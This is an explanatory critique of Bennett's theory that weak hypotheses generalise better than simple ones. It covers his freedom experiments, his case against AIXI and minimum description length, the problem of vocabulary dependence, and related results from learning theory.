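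If one attempt has probability q of matching the example, K independent attempts have probability 1 − (1 − q)^K of producing at least one match. Suppose twelve outputs are equally likely to be the example. With K = 1, a model that always gives the same output and a model that gives all twelve equally often both match one time in twelve. With K = 8, the repetitive model still matches one time in twelve, while the varied one matches about half the time. Bennett proves that for any K above 1, the best policy in this setting is to spread outputs evenly over all the acceptable ones. Gladstone and colleagues describe exploration as a "third pretraining axis", another quantity that developers can scale up. Bennett argues that the axis is freedom and that exploration is only the means to it.

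His Experiment 1 tested whether a larger K produces more freedom. He trained 144 small networks, using six values of K from 1 to 32 and two patterns of examples, with twelve networks for each combination. Each network could produce outputs near any of twelve target points. After training, he drew 240 outputs in each context and counted a target as permitted if at least one draw landed close to it. The freedom score for a context was the natural logarithm of 2^a − 1, where a is the number of permitted targets.

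When all twelve targets were equally common, the average score rose from zero at K = 1 to almost its maximum of 8.32 at K = 8. By K = 16, the networks reached all twelve targets. When the targets' frequencies depended on the context, the score was 5.03 higher at K = 8 than at K = 1, and 8.21 higher at K = 32.

The zero at K = 1 is ambiguous, because Bennett gave the same score to a network that permitted one target and to a network that reached none. Squared error pushes a model with a single attempt towards the average of the twelve targets. That average lies about 0.96 from each target, outside the radius of 0.64 within which Bennett counted a hit. Part of the gain from a larger K may therefore have come from networks producing valid outputs instead of averages.

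More freedom did not always help, either. With context-dependent frequencies, the chance that at least one of eight outputs matched the example rose from .32 at K = 1 to .71 at K = 8, then fell to .65 at K = 32, while freedom kept rising. Bennett's explanation is that a model can permit an output but produce it too rarely for it to appear in eight attempts.

Experiment 2 tested whether freedom is a good criterion for choosing between trained models. Bennett built 30 synthetic "worlds", each with twelve possible outputs. A few outputs were very common in the training data and the rest were rare, but the test contexts required all twelve equally often. For each world, he trained 48 candidate models and compared two ways of picking one. Ordinary validation chose the model that scored best on data like the training data. The freedom selector kept the models within 3% of that best score and ranked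 them mainly by estimated freedom.

| Average over 30 worlds | Chosen by validation | Chosen by freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Match within eight attempts, test contexts | .317 | .389 |
| Match within eight attempts, training-like data | .787 | .765 |
| Distinct outputs produced in test contexts | 5.8 | 8.5 |

The freedom selector won in 29 of the 30 worlds, but Bennett states several limits on this result. His selector used 256 unlabelled test contexts in each world, which the validation method did not. He used the same 240 draws both to choose a model and to score it, so a model could benefit twice from the same lucky draws. He also designed the worlds to reward breadth, by moving from unequal to equal frequencies. The models chosen for freedom did slightly worse on data like the training data.

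The selectors also tended to pick models with different amounts of training computation. Selecting by validation gave K = 8 in every world, while selecting by freedom gave K = 16 in 29 of them. The models chosen for freedom had used 43% more computation, measured as K times the number of updates. When Bennett compared models with the same K and number of updates, the gain fell from .072 to .006. It was still positive on average in all 30 worlds, but he had not planned this comparison in advance. The comparison also left each selector only four models to choose from at a time, which limits how much any criterion could gain. A cautious reading is that freedom has a small advantage at equal settings, and that most of the .072 gain is tied to the choice of K and training length.

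Neither experiment can distinguish freedom from a count of distinct outputs. If a context permits a outputs, and a is more than a few, the logarithm of 2^a − 1 is almost exactly 0.693 times a. The average freedom scores in Experiment 2, 4.03 and 5.91, are within half a percent of 0.693 times the average numbers of outputs. Bennett says that freedom carries more information than a count when outputs can be refined in different ways, but these tests treated all twelve outputs alike. They also compared freedom with validation, not simplicity, so they do not bear directly on the choice between weak and short hypotheses.

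Freedom is harder to measure in larger models. A language model normally gives every possible next token some positive probability, so under the literal definition all such models permit everything and are equally free. Bennett recommends deciding in advance which outputs count as permitted, because a different rule would change the scores. In August 2026 he was running a third experiment, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to test selection for freedom within the training process.

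## What Bennett concludes about Occam's razor and general intelligence

Bennett treats weakness as a theory of intelligence as well as a rule for choosing hypotheses. In 2023 he wrote that the ability to generalise is "arguably intelligence". Any system with enough memory can eventually master a task by storing every case, so in the later paper *Is Complexity an Illusion?* he equates intelligence with sample efficiency, meaning that a learner is more intelligent if it needs fewer examples to find the rule behind them. If the weakest correct hypothesis is the most likely to generalise, a learner that chooses it is as intelligent as its vocabulary allows.

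This step has the same counting problem as the proofs. Bennett scores a selection rule by checking whether it ranks each pair of hypotheses according to their chances of generalising to a random task. He says no rule scores better than weakness. But if a task may accept any set of the available decisions and generalising requires exact correctness, all hypotheses have the same chance. A rule that ranked no hypothesis above another would then score perfectly, and weakness would lose a point for every pair it ranked. If generalising requires only compatibility, weakness correctly orders every pair whose weaknesses differ. The argument therefore supports a narrower idea of intelligence, the ability to avoid ruling out what one will later need.

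### Three strategies for general intelligence

In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) adopts AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which include energy as well as data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and run useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against acting on it.

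Bennett sorts the ways of making systems more intelligent into three strategies. Scale-maxing adds computing power, data and model size. Simp-maxing covers minimum description length and AIXI. W-maxing is Bennett's own preference for weak constraints. He also includes in it delegating control to lower levels, as when cells in a body adapt without instructions from the brain. The theorem does not cover delegation, which he supports by comparison with biology. He expects AGI to combine the strategies.

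Bennett thinks scale-maxing, which has dominated recent AI, has a lasting defect. He wrote in 2025 that scaled models such as GPT-4 struggle with novelty "and always will", because novel cases are by definition those with few examples. This has been a poor forecast of what AI can do. In 2026, AI systems solved many long-standing open problems in mathematics whose solutions were not in any training set.

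Such results still don't settle the question of sample efficiency. A model trained on a large share of published mathematics, and able to try one approach after another while a program checks each step, may solve a new problem even if it learns slowly from examples. Bennett also conceded that scaling would work "eventually", and he classes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 as hybrids, so he could attribute the solutions to something besides scale. To settle the question, researchers would have to train two learners on the same data and count how many further examples each needed to learn an unfamiliar task.

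In the 2023 paper, Bennett had already applied weakness to two existing kinds of system, but he tested neither application. The first was the Apperception Engine, a DeepMind program by Richard Evans and colleagues that finds rules behind sequences of observations. Evans credited its success to constraints drawn from Kant's philosophy. Bennett credits it to the engine using a vocabulary suited to its sequences and considering only rules that apply to all objects, which he says makes the rules weak. But a rule about all objects normally forbids more than the same rule about one object. Bennett's own example of a restrictive statement, "All things are blue crabs", applies to all objects. He may mean that general rules leave out incidental details, but he did not measure the weakness of the engine's rules.

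Bennett also suggested that language models fabricate because developers train them only to minimise loss and not to maximise weakness. Definitions he introduced in August 2026 give reason to doubt this. He calls a generator sound if it produces only outputs that really occur in a given context, and complete if it can produce all of them. Fabrication is a failure of soundness. Freedom concerns how much a generator can still produce, so a model could gain freedom in contexts it has not seen by permitting more falsehoods.

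### Why simplicity seems to work

Bennett accepts that simple hypotheses often generalise well in practice. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* is his attempt to explain this without giving simplicity any causal role. A fact in his model is a set of states, namely those in which it is true. The switch and the lamp give four states:

| State | Switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | on |
| 2 | up | off |
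| 3 | down | on |
| 4 | down | off |

The fact p ("the switch is up") is {1, 2} and q ("the lamp is on") is {1, 3}, so the statement {p, q} is true only in state 1. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, it also contains b = {1}, and {b} expresses in one fact what {p, q} expresses in two. A single fact can replace any other combination of facts in the same way. Length then cannot show which hypotheses generalise, and Bennett concludes that complexity is an illusion created by the choice of vocabulary.

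The proof has a gap because Bennett treats {b} and {p, q} as equivalent, meaning that they have the same extension, but under his definition they do not. The statement {b} belongs to its own extension but not to that of {p, q}, since it contains neither p nor q. Eight facts are true in state 1, so seven others can be added to {b} and six to {p, q}, which gives them weaknesses of 2⁷ = 128 and 2⁶ = 64. The conclusion about length still holds if statements count as equivalent whenever they are true in the same states. But Bennett holds that simplicity is a property of form and weakness a property of function, and these two statements have the same truth conditions yet differ in weakness because of their form.

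Real learners have finite vocabularies. Bennett supports this with the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a bounded region can contain. In a finite vocabulary, only some constraints can be written as a single fact. If weak constraints tend to have short forms, then short hypotheses will generalise well because they are weak, and weakness will be a confounder, causing both the shortness and the generalisation. Bennett compares this to ambulances. People picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die, but the cause is the injury that led someone to call it.

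He then argues that selection causes weak constraints to take short forms. Engineers design programming languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours organisms that adapt. Both also benefit from small vocabularies, because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with the number of facts in the vocabulary, and more statements take longer to search. On his account, a small vocabulary that has to express weak constraints will express them briefly.

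Bennett gives no measurements of real vocabularies to support this. Part of the correlation would exist without selection, because removing a fact from a statement makes it both shorter and weaker. Efficiency also favours short forms for whatever comes up often, even if it is very specific, as with "Mum", a short word for one person. The account also fits poorly with the theorem's assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends that assumption by saying that the environment favours no goal over another, but organisms and engineers face some tasks far more often than others, and those frequencies would shape their vocabularies.

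If Bennett is right about selection, Occam's razor keeps much of its practical value. Someone working in a well-designed language would have good reason to trust short hypotheses, even if shortness did not cause their success.

### The case against AIXI

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Theorists fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. The choice matters little for prediction in the long run, because changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, and the bound on errors changes accordingly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this is not true of Hutter's AIXI, because an agent that chooses its actions may never try the ones that would correct a bad starting assumption.

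Their "dogmatic prior" shows how this can happen. For any computable policy, however poor, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Some versions of AIXI's prior give this environment a very large weight. While AIXI follows the policy, this environment and the normal mixture predict the same observations, so experience never reduces that weight.

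The proof gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is any small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the weight is about 99%. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating can then be worth at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01.

Legg–Hutter intelligence also depends on the machine. It measures an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Leike and Hutter proved that under a different prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

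*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2024) extends this to software in general. What a program does depends on the hardware that runs it, so Bennett regards claims about the intelligence of software alone as subjective. He calls the opposing view computational dualism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He instead describes agent, body and environment together as facts about states.

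However, Leike and Hutter's result concerns agents whose actions affect what they observe. They say that compression and prediction "work for any choice of UTM", the universal Turing machine used as the reference machine. Bennett's theorem and his binary arithmetic experiment concern a learner that receives its examples, which is closer to prediction. The constant can still be large, and if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the learner is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors. But the remedies that Leike and Hutter mention, such as an added drive to explore, would be just as useful to an agent that preferred weak hypotheses, because preferring a hypothesis does not make an agent test it.

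### Weakness and the choice of vocabulary

Bennett says that weakness avoids AIXI's dependence on a reference machine. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) calls weakness "representation-invariant" and objects to length-based priors because a change of vocabulary can change what counts as short. The same objection applies to weakness, since a change of vocabulary can also change what counts as weak.

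Suppose the vocabulary contains p, q and a fact z that is true only in state 4, where the switch is down and the lamp is off. The child task has two situations, {p, q} and {z}, each with only one available decision. That decision is correct in {p, q} and wrong in {z}. The hypotheses {p}, {q} and {p, q} are all correct, while ∅ fails because it permits {z}. Now let r be a fact true only in state 2, where the switch is up and the lamp is off, and let s be a fact true only in state 3, where the switch is down and the lamp is on.

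| Vocabulary | Weakness of {p} | Weakness of {q} | Weakest correct hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, z | 2 | 2 | {p} and {q} tie |
| p, q, z, r | 3 | 2 | {p} |
| p, q, z, s | 2 | 3 | {q} |

The examples are the same in every row, and both hypotheses always have length 1. Yet a learner with a term for a dead bulb concludes that the switch must be up, while a learner with a term for a lamp that burns with the switch down concludes that the lamp must be on. The difference in weakness between the two hypotheses can be arbitrarily large. If a learner had ten terms for faults that could all occur together when the switch was up and the lamp off, {p} would have weakness 1,025 and {q} would still have 2.

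In August 2026 Bennett acknowledged that changing the language changes the score, "so comparison requires one fixed embodied language and rule". This still allows a limited invariance, because once the language is fixed, rewriting a network's weights without changing its outputs leaves its freedom unchanged. That is what "reparameterisation-invariant" means in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*. But program length has a similar invariance. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and once the machine is fixed, this length does not depend on how the function is written. Bennett has to choose a vocabulary and Hutter has to choose a reference machine, and the data do not determine either choice.

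*No Selves, No Consciousness* also includes a simulation with random vocabularies of 9 to 13 facts. The weakest and shortest correct hypotheses differed in about 31% of tasks. When each unseen requirement was equally likely to occur or not, choosing the shortest lost an average of 13 bits, meaning that the odds of generalising fell by a factor of about 8,000. Choosing the weakest lost nothing, as the compatibility theorem guarantees. When requirements had unequal probabilities, the average losses were 7.3 bits for the shortest and 0.2 for the weakest. This suggests that the weakest hypothesis's advantage does not depend on exactly equal probabilities. The simulation does not test invariance, because each comparison took place within one vocabulary.

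Bennett proposes preferring a vocabulary that allows weaker correct hypotheses for the task. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* he derives from this an upper bound on intelligence, which a learner reaches by choosing the weakest correct hypothesis in the best vocabulary. The ideal vocabulary contains every fact, which is impossible for a physical system, so Bennett infers that AGI "will be safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. The conclusion about safety does not follow, because a system could fall well short of the bound and still be dangerous. He also does not estimate how close to the bound a machine could get.

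The preference for general hypotheses is much older than Bennett's work. In the late 1970s Tom Mitchell introduced version spaces, a method that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the examples by recording only the most general and the most specific ones. In the task above, {p} and {q} are the most general and {p, q} is the most specific. Mitchell's method leaves {p} and {q} unranked until a further example separates them. Counting their completions to compare their weakness can rank them immediately, but this is the step that depends on the vocabulary.

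### What learning theory supports

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, develops an argument for simplicity that does not assume the world is simple. It draws on the mathematics of when performance on a sample is a reliable guide to performance on new cases. Simplicity here is a property of a whole class of hypotheses, and a class is simple if it cannot fit every pattern of labels. For example, straight lines can separate three suitably placed points on a plane in all eight possible ways, but they cannot separate any four points in all sixteen. The class's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is therefore three.

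If a class of hypotheses has finite capacity, and the examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases, then with enough examples the error on the sample is probably close to the true error for every hypothesis in the class. Classes with less capacity have stronger guarantees. A learner that needs a richer class can add a penalty for capacity to its training error and minimise the sum. Sterkenburg, building on an argument he published in 2025, defends some preference for simplicity over fit as a means to an end, because a learner has to accept it to benefit from the guarantees.

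A finite vocabulary already restricts the class in this way. Ten facts allow at most 1,024 statements. By a standard bound, after 199 random labelled examples there is at least a 95% probability that every statement that fits them all, weak or strong, has a true error of at most 5%. Within such a class, the choice between weak and short hypotheses matters most when examples are scarce.

This theory does not justify preferring a short individual hypothesis, however. Neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still generalise, and a common explanation is that training finds a simple network among the many that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that theorems link simplicity to generalisation for classes, but not for individual networks. Their argument supports Bennett's criticism of simp-maxing. But weakness is also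 a property of individual hypotheses, and his valid theorem links it to generalisation only by assuming a particular pattern of future demands.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, strengthened the connection between neural networks and short programs. Musat studied networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. The smallest weight norm (a measure of the weights' total size) such a network needs to compute a function grows in proportion to K/log₂K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. Developers routinely penalise large weights, which by this theorem could favour functions with short programs. However, the theorem describes the weights with the smallest norm, which training may not find. Musat also names dependence on the programming language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory.

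### Reception

The university accepted Bennett's thesis without corrections, and Bennett prints excerpts from two anonymous examiners' reports at the front. One examiner calls the work "a foundational advance" in the understanding of inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some hypotheses over others. The other praises the synthesis and notes that some of the individual ideas have precursors. Bennett chose the excerpts, which contain no assessment of particular proofs. Nora Belrose's objection to how he counted tasks has changed the theory more visibly than any other criticism. In August 2026 Bennett still described the theory as "a fairly obscure theory".
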